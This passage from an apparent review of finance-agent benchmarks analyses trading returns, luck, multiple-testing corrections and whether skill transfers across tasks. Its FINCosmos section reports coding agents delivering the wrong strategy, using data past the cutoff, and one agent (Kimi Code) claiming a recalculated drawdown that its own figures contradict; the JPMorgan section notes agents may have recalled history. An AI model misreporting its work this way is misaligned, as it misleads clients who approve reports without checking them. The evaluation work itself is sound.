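A simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent in 2020 and 2026, a result the paper emphasizes, but it was the best of five textbook rules in those years. The other four earned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and the trend-following rule lost more in 2022 than five of the six models did. Picking the best rule after seeing the results can mistake luck for skill, just as picking the best agent can.

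### Choosing shares and reading headlines

A year of trading produces only one annual return but many decisions. The agents made 9,101 purchases and sales. Over the next five trading days, the shares they bought beat SPY by an average of 0.18% and the shares they sold beat it by 0.32%. The paper concludes that the agents tended to sell too early. However, the list contains companies that are large today, and its average share beat SPY by about 0.2% a week over the three periods. Most of the 0.32% therefore matches what the average share on the list gained over SPY.

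Comparing the agents with random choices avoids this problem. For each decision, the benchmark kept the date and direction but replaced the share with a random one from the same sector, 1,000 times. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. A second test kept the daily size of every holding and changed only which companies were held. The agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile, so choosing particular companies within a sector added nothing measurable.

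The five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with positive news. But the benchmark's news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the share's return relative to SPY over the next five days. Two of the models were also rerun without headlines, and then with each share's headlines replaced by another company's.

| Change | Effect on return over the period | 95% interval |
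|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 points | −3.4 to +2.7 |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 points | −5.3 to +1.1 |

These results provide no evidence that the headlines helped, but the intervals are wide enough that real headlines could still have been worth up to three points over a period. The agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines, though the wrong company's headlines made no measurable difference to it.

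The agents may have traded too late. In 2026, news about earnings or company forecasts moved ten widely covered shares by an average of 0.40% relative to SPY within about an hour. Someone who traded after that hour and held until the next day's close would have earned another 0.41% after costs, but this gain varied too much from case to case to be distinguishable from zero. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date, the error described in the previous section, would have made trading on the news look far more profitable.

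### Market timing in the 2020 crash

SPY lost about a third of its value between 19 February and 23 March 2020, and had fully recovered by August. On average, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the peak, 14% at the low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. SPY had to rise about 51% from the low to return to its peak. A portfolio with 14% in SPY at the low would gain only about 7% from that rise if it bought no more.

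Timing can greatly affect returns even if average market exposure stays the same. Suppose the market falls by 20% one month and rises by 25% the next, which brings it back to where it started. Three investors each hold an average of 50% of their money in an index fund over the two months. The one who holds 50% in both months gains 1.3%. The one who holds 80% during the fall and 20% during the recovery loses 11.8%, and the one who does the reverse gains 15.2%.

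The factor regression doesn't separate timing from selection, because it assumes that a portfolio's beta stays the same. It gives the second investor a beta of 0.47 and an alpha of −6.7% a month over her two months, although she never chose individual companies. Poor timing may also explain part of GPT-5.6 Luna's alpha of −8.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's −9.2% in 2020, though the paper treats alpha as a measure of selection. The test that replaced shares but kept the size of each holding is better evidence about selection, since it leaves timing unchanged.

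Instructions in the prompt could change how much the agents held in stocks. In a smaller study with GPT-5.6 Luna, an instruction to keep at least 30% in cash when market conditions were uncertain or poor reduced the share of money in stocks by 30.3 points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. Requiring 30% cash at all times had a similar effect. Holding more cash raised the return by 11.9 points in 2022 but lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, so the instruction mostly changed the agent's exposure to the market.

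### JPMorgan's allocation agents

In July 2026, JPMorgan's strategists reported much better results from agents that divide money between shares and bonds. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), all eight agents beat both a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's rules-based model.

The agents, which used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, classified the market as "Goldilocks" (steady growth with low inflation), reflation, stagflation or risk-off, then chose an allocation. Over two decades, the best agent beat the 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year with lower volatility, according to Finance News Network's *JPMorgan Tests AI for Ambitious Capital Allocation*. The comparison with the bank's own model was risk-adjusted, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional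 investment portfolios in a simulation*, so an agent could beat that model with steadier returns even if they were no higher.

The main concern is that a model could recognize late 2008 and label it "risk-off" from memory. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. In the Chinese news report *AI基金经理更厉害？*, 李 explains that the strategists also warned against overconfidence based on in-sample backtests, which test a strategy on the same data that shaped it.

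Higher exposure to shares is another possible explanation. If shares beat bonds by 6 points a year, an agent that held an average of 72% in shares would beat a 60/40 portfolio by about 0.7 points without any timing skill. The lower volatility makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, since holding more shares usually means larger swings. To check, the bank could compare each agent with a fixed mix that holds the agent's average percentage in shares.

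The lead could also be due to chance. Over 20 years, an average lead of 0.7 points a year is at least two standard errors above zero only if the yearly gap between the agent's return and the 60/40 portfolio's has a standard deviation below about 1.6 points (0.7 × √20 / 2). If returns on shares and bonds typically differ by 16 points a year, an agent whose share allocation is typically ten points away from 60% already has a gap that variable. Eight winning agents are better evidence than one, but they traded through the same market history and probably made many of the same decisions.

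These results don't necessarily conflict with those from rta-bench-1. An agent can mistime 2020 and still come out ahead over 20 years, and moving into bonds is different from moving into cash. A direct comparison would give both groups the same stock fund, bond fund and T-bills, with trading costs and repeated runs. It would score them on the same dates, all after their training cutoffs, and compare them with fixed mixes of those assets. Detecting an advantage of 0.7 points would take many years of new data.

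### Two kinds of luck

An agent's return depends partly on randomness in the model's answers and partly on what the market happened to do. In rta-bench-1, when the same model was run twice over the same period with only the random seed changed (the number that determines a run's random choices), the two runs ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

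GPT-5.6 Luna earned 1.5% in a 2026 run and 16.1% in a repeat with the same seed and slightly different code. SPY earned 12.1%. Both runs had a beta of 0.35, but the estimated alpha was −4.0% in the first and +11.1% in the second. Someone who saw only one run could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

If returns are roughly normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points implies that a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. To detect a true difference of 3 points between two models at two standard errors, a researcher would need about 19 runs of each:

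2 × 4.6 × √(2 / 19) ≈ 3.0

More runs average out the model's randomness, but they all trade in the same market. An agent that happened to own the year's best-performing share in every run would still have had only one lucky year. The alpha of a single run, estimated from about a year of returns, had a median standard error of 7.2 points, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14% to stand out. Over T years, the standard error falls to about 7.2/√T. To put a true alpha of 3% two standard errors above zero therefore takes:

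T = (2 × 7.2 / 3)² ≈ 23 years

Even then, about half of such tests would miss it, because the estimate is as likely to be below 3% as above it. A test would need to cover about 45 years to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The lack of a significant alpha in any single run is therefore weak evidence against modest skill. The average alpha over all 91 runs is more informative, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1% a year. But the calculation treats the 18 combinations of model and period as independent, even though all six models traded in the same three markets, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

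Changes to prompts also need repeated tests. In a pilot study with three models, adding four risk rules raised returns by an average of 7.3 points and improved results in eight of nine comparisons. In a follow-up with one of those models and two seeds, the same rules lowered returns by an average of 7.5 points. Neither average change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but a developer who ran only the pilot might have adopted the rules.

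### Correcting for many attempts

Publishing only the best of many versions of an agent flatters it in the same way as picking the best of Alpha Arena's 32 accounts. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction. They first calculate the Sharpe ratio that the best of N attempts would be expected to have if none had any skill:

SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

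Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The function z(p) gives the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The second step compares the observed ratio, SR, with SR₀:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, the Sharpe ratios are per period rather than annualized, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make a high Sharpe ratio less reliable. For example, a strategy that earns a little every day but occasionally loses a large amount can have a high Sharpe ratio until its first big loss.

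Suppose a developer tests 20 agents over 252 trading days, and the best has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.0. If the developer had tested only that agent, the ratio would be about two standard errors above zero, which corresponds to 98% confidence that the true ratio is positive. But the best of 20 independent agents with no skill would be expected to have a ratio of about 1.9. Measured against 1.9 instead of zero, the confidence falls to 54%. This figure, called the deflated Sharpe ratio, is far below the 95% that researchers usually require.

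Harvey (2013) describes a related method that reduces a reported Sharpe ratio, by what it calls a "haircut", to account for multiple tests. Either correction requires a complete count of attempts, including the prompts, models and trading rules that the developer abandoned. Attempts with closely correlated results should count for less. For JPMorgan's best agent, the count would have to include the other seven agents and any earlier versions.

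### Chinese shares with hidden names

Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026) discusses *From Knowing to Doing*, the study by Zhu and colleagues that introduced the KTD-Fin benchmark, so the article and the benchmark are not separate evidence. In the study, ten models traded Chinese shares without knowing the companies' names. The test ran from January 2024 to 10 April 2026, about 27 months rather than the 16 that Klement mentions.

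The models chose shares from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, using only price and volume data. Five of the ten beat the index's return of 36.9%. Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 85.3% with a maximum drawdown of 24.5%, but SFM, a small conventional model trained on past Chinese share data, earned 86.6% with a maximum drawdown of 7.4%.

KTD-Fin calculates alpha differently from rta-bench-1. Each day, it compares the returns of all available shares to estimate how much each style earned:

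share's return = common return + sum of (share's exposure to a style × that style's return) + remainder

The agent's selection alpha for the day is the average remainder of its shares, weighted by how much of each it held. The calculation uses the agent's actual holdings each day, so it doesn't assume a constant beta. The effect of changing market exposure over time goes mainly into the common part instead of alpha. The table shows the contributions for five agents, in percentage points, averaged over several runs.

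| Model | Total | Selection alpha | Style | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 11.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 23.6 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 22.0 | 32.1 |

The totals differ from the headline returns because the headline returns are medians over runs and include compounding. Qwen's lead over the index came from its exposure to investment styles, since its selection alpha was slightly negative.

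Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model with a positive alpha, but the differences among the leading models are too small to mean much. If rta-bench-1's standard error of 7.2 points a year is a rough guide, the standard error over this period would be about 11 points. Six of the ten alphas, from 0.2 to −14.9, would then be within two standard errors of zero.

The other four are much worse. The paper attributes them to poor stock selection, but trading costs may be part of the reason. These four agents had an annual turnover of 73 to 101 times their portfolios, while the other six had 14 to 44. Buying cost 0.05% and selling 0.15%, so a turnover of 100 would cost 10% a year if turnover counts both purchases and sales, or 20% if it counts only one. The formula for alpha doesn't include costs, but the totals in the table are close to the agents' actual returns, which do, so the costs may have ended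 up in alpha. An agent with high trading costs might improve a great deal just by trading less.

### Smaller companies, stronger models and faster trading

Both benchmarks use large companies, whose share prices usually react quickly to news because many investors follow them. Smaller companies' share prices can react more slowly, so an agent might have more chance to profit from the news, although trading would also cost more.

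The agents in rta-bench-1 used small and mid-size models, had no tools or long-term memory, and made decisions once a week. KTD-Fin tested stronger models every trading day and let them use research tools, but gave them no news or company accounts. Neither benchmark includes the strongest models of late 2026, or agents with private data or a proven trading signal of their own.

A study of a different kind of system suggests public information can be more valuable than these results imply. Stanford's business school describes an "AI analyst" that adjusted mutual funds' portfolios using only public information. In a simulation of 1990 to 2020, it added $17.1 million a quarter to the funds' actual returns, while the human managers had generated $2.8 million of benchmark-adjusted return. The system started from portfolios that professionals had already chosen, so the result doesn't show that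 an agent could do as well starting with cash. A factor regression on the additional returns would help show how much came from picking better shares and how much from a change in investment style.

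## Whether success in one kind of financial work carries over to another

A leaderboard usually covers one kind of task, but people use it to choose agents for other kinds. A bank may assume that the top agent on a trading leaderboard would also be good at auditing, which is reasonable only if agents that do well at one tend to do well at the other. *Herculean* tests this most directly, because it runs the same 30 agents on four kinds of work.

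### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. For every pair of agents, it checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order in trading, but in the order B, A, C in auditing. Two of the three pairs keep the same order (A above C and B above C) and one pair switches, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

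Three agents are too few to show whether success carries over. Three of the six possible auditing orders would give a tau of at least 0.33, so unrelated rankings would reach that value half the time. With thirty agents, which form 435 pairs, tau for two unrelated rankings would fall between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 95% of cases.

### Four jobs for 30 agents

Peng and colleagues combined six models with five harnesses and ran each combination three times on every job. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two small Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 4 billion parameters. The harnesses were ReAct (a minimal loop of reasoning and tool use), Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. The market tasks replayed January to March 2026.

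| Workflow | What the agent sees | What it does | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Prices, indicators, news summaries and filings for one of four stocks | Bets on a rise, bets on a fall or stays out, on each of 61 days | Return, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown |
| Hedging | The same data for eight stocks, and statistics comparing any two | Picks two stocks on the first day, then decides daily which to own and which to short | Return, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown |
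| Market reports | Data on one stock and its peers, with 16 weekly statistics | Writes a report and gives a rating in each of 13 weeks | An LLM judge grades the report out of 10, and a program computes the ratings' return |
| Auditing | One figure in a filing, with its tags and calculation links | Gives the reported value and the value it should have | Share of 67 cases with both values right |

In the hedging task, the agent puts half its money into one stock and shorts the other for the same amount. If both fall by 10%, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other, so the agent profits only if the stock it owns does better than the one it shorted. Unlike in the trading task, "Hold" means keeping the current position.

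A Sharpe ratio can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct answers, so Peng and colleagues convert each result into a rank from 0 (worst of the 30 agents) to 100 (best) and average the ranks within each workflow. These scores measure how an agent compares with the other 29, not how well it does the job.

### A different winner in each workflow

The table shows the combination with the best result in each workflow, followed by the one with the best overall score. Trading returns are averages over the four stocks.

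| Combination | Trading return | Hedging return | Report quality | Auditing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw + GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | −1.2% | 8.4 | 30.9% |
| Claude Code + Qwen3.5-9B | −6.2% | 7.0% | 6.7 | 13.9% |
| OpenClaw + DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | −4.2% | 8.8 | 52.7% |
| Claude Code + DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4.5% | −9.5% | 8.7 | 54.7% |
| Hermes + DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.4% | −1.1% | 8.8 | 51.7% |

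Claude Code with Qwen3.5-9B came first in hedging and last in auditing. Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score (74.3) but lost money in both trading and hedging.

Kendall's tau between the rankings of agents on pairs of workflows ranged from −0.23 to 0.38. Only the rankings for market reports and auditing showed statistically significant agreement, so the 0.38 must belong to them. At that value, two rankings put a pair of agents in the same order about 69% of the time. Peng and colleagues call the overall pattern "fragmented capability" and conclude that success in one workflow is limited evidence of ability in another.

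None of the 30 combinations made money on all four stocks in the trading task. The stocks fell by between 7% and 23%, so an agent had to short them or time its purchases well to make a profit. Only one combination made money on Nvidia, and it lost money on the other three stocks. On average across the four stocks, all 30 did better than buy-and-hold, but 27 still lost money.

Only seven of the 30 combinations made money in hedging. Five of the seven used the small Qwen models, which were among the weakest at auditing. Luck explains this at least as plausibly as any skill small models may have at choosing pairs of stocks. Claude Code with Qwen3.5-9B chose a different pair in each of its three runs, so its average return of 7% didn't come from repeating one good choice.

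### How much of the disagreement is noise

Random variation in two sets of scores lowers the correlation between them. If half of a hedging result is luck, hedging and trading ranks will differ even if both jobs require the same skill. Peng and colleagues publish the spread across each combination's three runs, so readers can estimate the size of this effect.

| Result | Standard deviation across the 30 averages | Typical standard error of one average | Share of variance due to differences between runs |
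|---|---|---|---|
| Trading (Sharpe ratio) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 36% |
| Hedging (Sharpe ratio) | 1.18 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Auditing (accuracy, in points) | 11.7 | 2.3 | 4% |

The last column is the square of the standard error divided by the square of the standard deviation. Its complement is the reliability of the score, which is 0.64 for trading and 0.47 for hedging. Reliability limits how large a correlation a test can find:

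observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

For trading and hedging, the square root is about 0.55, so we would expect a correlation of only 0.55 even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated. The correlation between the published Sharpe ratios is about −0.08. With 30 combinations, this is compatible with a correlation between Sharpe ratios of up to about 0.29, and so with a correlation between the underlying abilities of up to about 0.5. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 30 combinations share only six models. The results make it unlikely that trading and hedging depend on exactly the same ability, but they don't rule out a substantial overlap.

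Only the auditing and market report rankings agree significantly, and both are based at least partly on the most repeatable results. Auditing accuracy varies little from run to run. Report quality, which makes up half of the market report score, also varies little for most combinations. Noise would therefore be expected to hide agreement less between these two rankings than between others. GPT-5.4 is an exception to this agreement, because its reports scored between 8.4 and 8.6, among the best, but it got only 26% to 33% of the audits right.

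Every run traded in the same quarter, so the results also depend on luck in how the market moved during that period. Claude Sonnet 5 lost between 21% and 28% on Nvidia in all five harnesses, while the share fell by only 8%. The loss was repeatable, but a habit that loses money in one quarter may make money in the next. Agents in every harness tended to buy a stock after it had risen over the previous five days and short it after a fall. Their actions had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with those past returns and slightly below zero with the next day's returns. Whether this habit makes money depends largely on whether the market keeps moving in the same direction.

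### The same agents five months later

In August and September 2026, Peng and colleagues ran a live test of whether success carries over even within one workflow. They selected the three combinations with the best average Sharpe ratios in each market workflow and ran each one three more times.

The three selected for trading had earned an average of 2.7% in early 2026, when buy-and-hold lost 14.3%. In the live test, they lost 1.7% while buy-and-hold gained 11.3%. None beat buy-and-hold on any of the four stocks. The three selected for hedging went from an average gain of 5.7% to a loss of 0.3%.

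Falls like these are expected when researchers pick the best of 30 noisy results. Nine combinations over two months are not enough to show that the agents have no trading skill. But if an agent's trading results are a poor guide to its later trading results, their failure to predict its auditing accuracy is weak evidence about whether the two jobs need different abilities.

Report quality was much more stable. The three combinations selected for market reports scored 8.8, 6.2 and 4.6 out of 10 in early 2026 and 8.7, 6.3 and 4.1 in the live test, even though a different model wrote the grading criteria and one of the two models that wrote the reference reports had changed. A buyer can trust such a score considerably more to predict the quality of the next report.

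A better test of whether trading and hedging require different skills would run all 30 combinations in several quarters. Researchers could then compare how well a combination's trading rank predicts its later trading ranks with how well it predicts its hedging ranks. If it predicted later trading ranks clearly better, that would be good evidence that the skills differ.

### Model or harness

DeepSeek-V3.2's auditing accuracy ranged from 15.9% in ReAct, its worst harness, to 46.8% in OpenClaw, its best, largely because it often failed to submit a valid answer. This happened in 59.2% of cases in ReAct but only 1.5% in OpenClaw. Among valid submissions, about 39% were correct in ReAct and 47% in OpenClaw. The model did nearly as badly in Claude Code as in ReAct, with 40.8% of its submissions invalid. Claude Code reaches models from other companies through a translation program, so some of the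 failures there may be compatibility problems.

The harness mattered much less for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored between 49.3% and 54.7% depending on the harness. Across all 30 combinations of model and harness, the model explains about 72% of the variance in auditing accuracy and the harness about 8%. Most of the rest comes from pairings that worked badly, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 with ReAct. In trading, the harness explains only about 4% of the variance in Sharpe ratios, roughly what differences between runs would produce on their own.

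Peng and colleagues also argue that the best harness depends on the workflow. When they ranked the five harnesses separately for each model, Claude Code had the best average rank in trading (1.83) and the worst in auditing (4.00), while Codex was best in auditing (2.25) and near the bottom in trading (3.67). Each average covers only six models, so if the ranks were random, it would have a standard error of about 0.58 around an expected value of 3. Only Claude Code's 1.83 is at least two standard errors from 3, and it would be unsurprising for chance to produce one average that extreme among the 20 in the study.

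When harnesses running the same model were ranked in two different workflows, the two rankings were negatively correlated in 16 of 36 comparisons, while random rankings would give about 15. This supports the advice not to choose a harness for one job because it did well at another, but it isn't evidence that strength in one workflow causes weakness in another.

### Better reports did not earn better returns

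Peng and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of an analyst's report and the return on the rating it is meant to support. They ran a regression on 120 results, one per stock for each combination of model and harness. After they adjusted for differences between stocks, models and harnesses, one extra point of report quality went with a return 0.25 percentage points lower, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without those adjustments, the rank correlation between report quality and return was 0.08. In the live test, the combination that wrote the best reports earned an average of 0.15% on its ratings, and the one that wrote the worst earned 0.22%.

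The two scores measure different things. The judge checks whether a report's facts are accurate, whether its claims match the evidence, and whether its rating follows from its argument. A report can satisfy all three and still recommend a stock that falls. No human expert validated the criteria, which come from comparing reports written by other language models.

The way missing reports were scored may also have hidden a positive relationship. A missing report scores zero for quality and counts as holding no position in the stock. Because all four stocks fell in early 2026, missing a report lowered an agent's quality score but protected it from losses. About 11% of the scheduled reports seem to have been missing in the first run of the 30 combinations. Repeating the regression without them would be an easy way to check for this effect.

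Three months is also too short to measure how useful an agent's ratings are. Suppose a stock moves up or down by 4% every week, and the ratings get the direction right 55% of the time. Taking a full position each week would earn an average of 0.4% a week, or about 5% over 13 weeks. Chance would move that result by about 14 percentage points for one stock, and by about 7 for the average of four unrelated stocks. Useful ratings could easily lose money over the quarter.

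The 120 results all depend on the same four share prices, so they don't solve this problem. Good reports did not reliably produce profits in that quarter, but the test can't show whether better analysis would be profitable over several years, which is closer to the period many investors care about.

### Chat rankings and professional tasks

Buyers may also choose a model for its general reputation. Yu and colleagues compared the returns of 21 models in their live trading test with the models' scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation was 0.054 for American stocks and −0.38 for prediction markets. With 21 models, chance alone would often produce correlations between about −0.43 and 0.43, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The stock returns also covered a narrow range, from 1.8% to 6.3% over 50 days, which left little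 room for a better model to stand out. These results are a good reason not to choose a trading agent by its chat ranking, but the negative correlation doesn't show that better chatbots make worse traders.

Similarly, models' scores on professional work correlate more strongly with their scores on financial retrieval than with their scores on trading. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in one harness and compared their financial results with their scores on GDPVal, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. GDPVal scores had a correlation of 0.62 with retrieving financial information, 0.36 with a combined score for options and cryptocurrency trading, and 0.16 with cryptocurrency trading alone. Retrieval and professional tasks both reward using tools well and organizing the output, which could explain the stronger correlation.

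The evidence that trading is a separate ability is again weak. With only 12 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.36 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8. Yuan and colleagues ran each model only once, on six cryptocurrency tasks, and seven of the models had nearly identical scores, probably because they traded very little or held their positions. Gemma3-27B did poorly on professional tasks but had the best cryptocurrency score, which fell from 62.7 to 34.2 when the researchers added small random errors to the prices and occasional spikes to the trading volumes.

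More runs can at least clarify how models rank within one task. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* ran eight agents per model in each of two experiments where agents could choose whether to stake on each round. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in both, with average returns of 20.9% and 19.6%, followed by Kimi K3 and then GPT-5.6 Sol. In another experiment, with four Claude models, Fable 5.1 cost nearly ten times as much to run as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 earned 7.3% and Opus 5.5 earned 10.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

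## Whether finished work is correct when the client accepts it

A client who orders a backtest will usually read the report and may approve it without opening the files behind it. A silent failure is finished work that the client accepts even though it is wrong in a way the report doesn't show. For example, the agent may have tested a different strategy from the one the client had in mind, or used data from after the decision date.

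Most of the tests described so far can't detect such failures, because their designers usually fix the request, the data and the timeline in advance. The agent then doesn't have to work out what the client wants, find data that others can trace to a source, or keep future information out of its own backtest. *FINCosmos*, the November 2026 benchmark by Cao and colleagues, leaves all three tasks to the agent.

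### A client with a hidden strategy

Each task starts with a program that builds a strategy by randomly choosing an option for each of six components: which shares to pick, when to be in the market, how to weight the holdings, how to limit losses, how to place orders, and what trading costs to assume. About 3.8 million combinations are possible, and the released test uses ten.

A language model then plays the client. It starts with one vague idea and reveals other details only when the agent raises them. If the agent asks how to limit losses, the client might say to move to cash once the portfolio has fallen 20% from its peak. If the delivered work departs from the strategy, the client says which part is wrong without explaining the rest.

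The agent has to find its own data on the web or through a financial data service. The client gives a cutoff date for the data, but nothing prevents the agent from downloading later figures. The agent then builds a backtest and delivers its code, results and report. A session lasts up to six turns, and the agent has up to 300 seconds for each of its turns.

Cao and colleagues grade the result on 45 dimensions, 15 of which are vetoes. Failing any one of these 15 rejects the whole session, however good the rest is. Seven vetoes concern the strategy and four the backtest. The other four cover the dates of the data, the support for the conclusions, and the conversation with the client.

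Programs decide many of these vetoes. They look for data from after the cutoff and for trades made too early to have been based on their signals. They also recalculate the returns from the trade log, a list of every purchase and sale, and compare them with the figures in the report. These checks need no reference answer, so the same programs can grade any strategy the generator draws.

### Where 120 sessions went wrong

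The researchers tested four coding agents: Codex (running GPT-6.1 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5), Kimi Code (Kimi K3) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each agent tried all ten tasks three times, for 120 sessions in total. Another 30 sessions used Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. The table shows the 120 agent sessions at four stages of the work.

| Stage | Passed this stage | Passed this and all earlier stages |
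|---|---|---|
| Delivered the client's strategy | 25 | 25 |
| Kept the data within the cutoff | 55 | 15 |
| Avoided look-ahead in the trades | 63 | 14 |
| Delivered trades that reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 |

The first stage is easier to pass than it sounds. An error in a detail fails the session only if the client had stated that detail. If it never came up, the error only lowers the score. An agent that asks about the loss limit and then implements it badly can therefore fail where one that never asked would pass. Even the model without tools passed this stage in 9 of its 30 sessions by describing a suitable plan.

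The agents asked about or proposed only 54% to 64% of the details missing from the opening request. When a detail never came up, the delivered strategy differed from the client's 66% to 83% of the time. Sessions where the agent raised more of these details had somewhat higher quality scores (rank correlation 0.25).

### Three ways to grade the same work

The simulated client accepted 35 of the 150 sessions. If acceptance had also required passing the four vetoes that an LLM judge decides alone, 17 would have remained, and none of the 35 passed all 15 vetoes.

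| System | Client accepted | Also passed the LLM judge's vetoes | Also passed all 15 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Kimi Code | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model without tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini CLI tied for first place on client acceptance but had no sessions left after the LLM judge's vetoes. The judge agreed with human experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa of 0.87 against 0.93), but it read the conversation and the report, where many of the errors weren't visible.

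In one of the accepted sessions, the client wanted a short-term reversal strategy, which buys shares that have recently fallen in the hope that they will recover. Kimi Code instead ranked shares by their momentum over 21 days, which favours recent winners. It also reported a maximum drawdown of 18.96% and claimed to have recalculated this from the portfolio values it delivered. Those values give a drawdown of 21.91%, which is above the client's 20% loss limit. A short spreadsheet calculation is enough to find the drawdown error, but finding the strategy error requires reading how the strategy selects shares.

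Among the 35 accepted sessions, the clearer errors were in the 15 that used a different strategy from the client's and the 15 that used later data or traded too early. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 15 and 30 sessions had at least one such error. In 29 of the 35, the trade log or the prices were missing, so nobody could recalculate the returns. That is a good reason to withhold approval, but it doesn't show that the returns are wrong.

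The simulated client may also have been easier to satisfy than a careful human. It was told to accept only results it could trace to trade dates and prices, yet most of the sessions it accepted lacked the trade log or the prices. It may have missed these gaps because it saw at most 12,000 characters of the delivered files per turn. The 35 acceptances are therefore better evidence that a client can miss errors in a convincing report than of how often real investors would miss them.

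### Whether the checks are too strict

Two of the vetoes may be too strict, but they explain very little of why no agent session passed. An audit of the results failed 119 of the 120 sessions, and a check that the record of the work is complete failed all 120. Without these two vetoes, only two sessions would have passed, both by Codex. Even in those two, the returns that the program could partly rebuild did not match the report.

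The time limit is a more serious concern. It cut off 70% of the agents' turns, and six full turns give an agent only half an hour to find data, build a backtest and write a report. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that agents might get further with longer turns. A client who can wait until the next day would learn more from a test that allowed several hours.

Two financial experts reviewed 60 failed sessions and attributed the first decisive error to the agent in 53, the simulated client in 3 and the grading programs in 4. This is good evidence that the simulated client and the grading programs usually worked as intended. The review couldn't establish whether the time limit was fair, because the experts could choose only among those three causes. The experts were also paid members of the research team, although they had not helped build the benchmark.

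The researchers also let a version of Claude Code keep a memory between sessions and gave it feedback after each attempt. It eventually passed all ten tasks, so it is possible to satisfy the full set of checks. It needed 506 sessions, with a median of 34.5 per task.

Those counts alone don't show that the agent learned. An agent with a constant 2% chance of passing each session would need an average of 50 sessions per task and a median of about 35, which is almost exactly what happened. The drop in failed vetoes is better evidence of learning. For the median task, they fell from 6.3 per session in the first five sessions to 2.6 in the last five before success.

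The agent partly learned which files the evaluator required, such as a trade log with prices, which is useful if clients want the same files. But it practised on the same ten hidden strategies, and the scores it received could have revealed parts of them. It also stopped practising a task after passing it once. The generator can produce new strategies, so the obvious next test is to give the trained agent ten it has never seen.

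### Spreadsheets, slide decks and deal work

Other benchmarks test AI agents on the kinds of documents that finance professionals produce for colleagues and clients. *Finch* (2025) uses spreadsheets and emails from Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, along with files from other institutions. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compare an AI's work with a professional's on the same task. Some of the tasks are for financial analysts.

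Three more papers cover investment banking, which includes advising companies on takeovers and helping them raise money. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks done by bankers, consultants and lawyers, in simulated offices full of files and messages. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) uses the work of junior bankers, such as building financial models in Excel and preparing presentations. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) sets longer assignments on company purchases and loans, which take a professional 27.1 hours on average.

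| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score counts | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Finch* | 172 | Jobs that human graders pass as a whole | 38.4% (GPT-5.1 Pro, December 2025) |
| *GDPval* | 220 in the public set | Work that experts rate at least as good as a professional's | 74.1% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240, including 80 in banking | Tasks that meet every criterion | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
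| *BankerToolBench* | 100 | Work close to needing only light edits | 16% (GPT-5.4, April 2026) |
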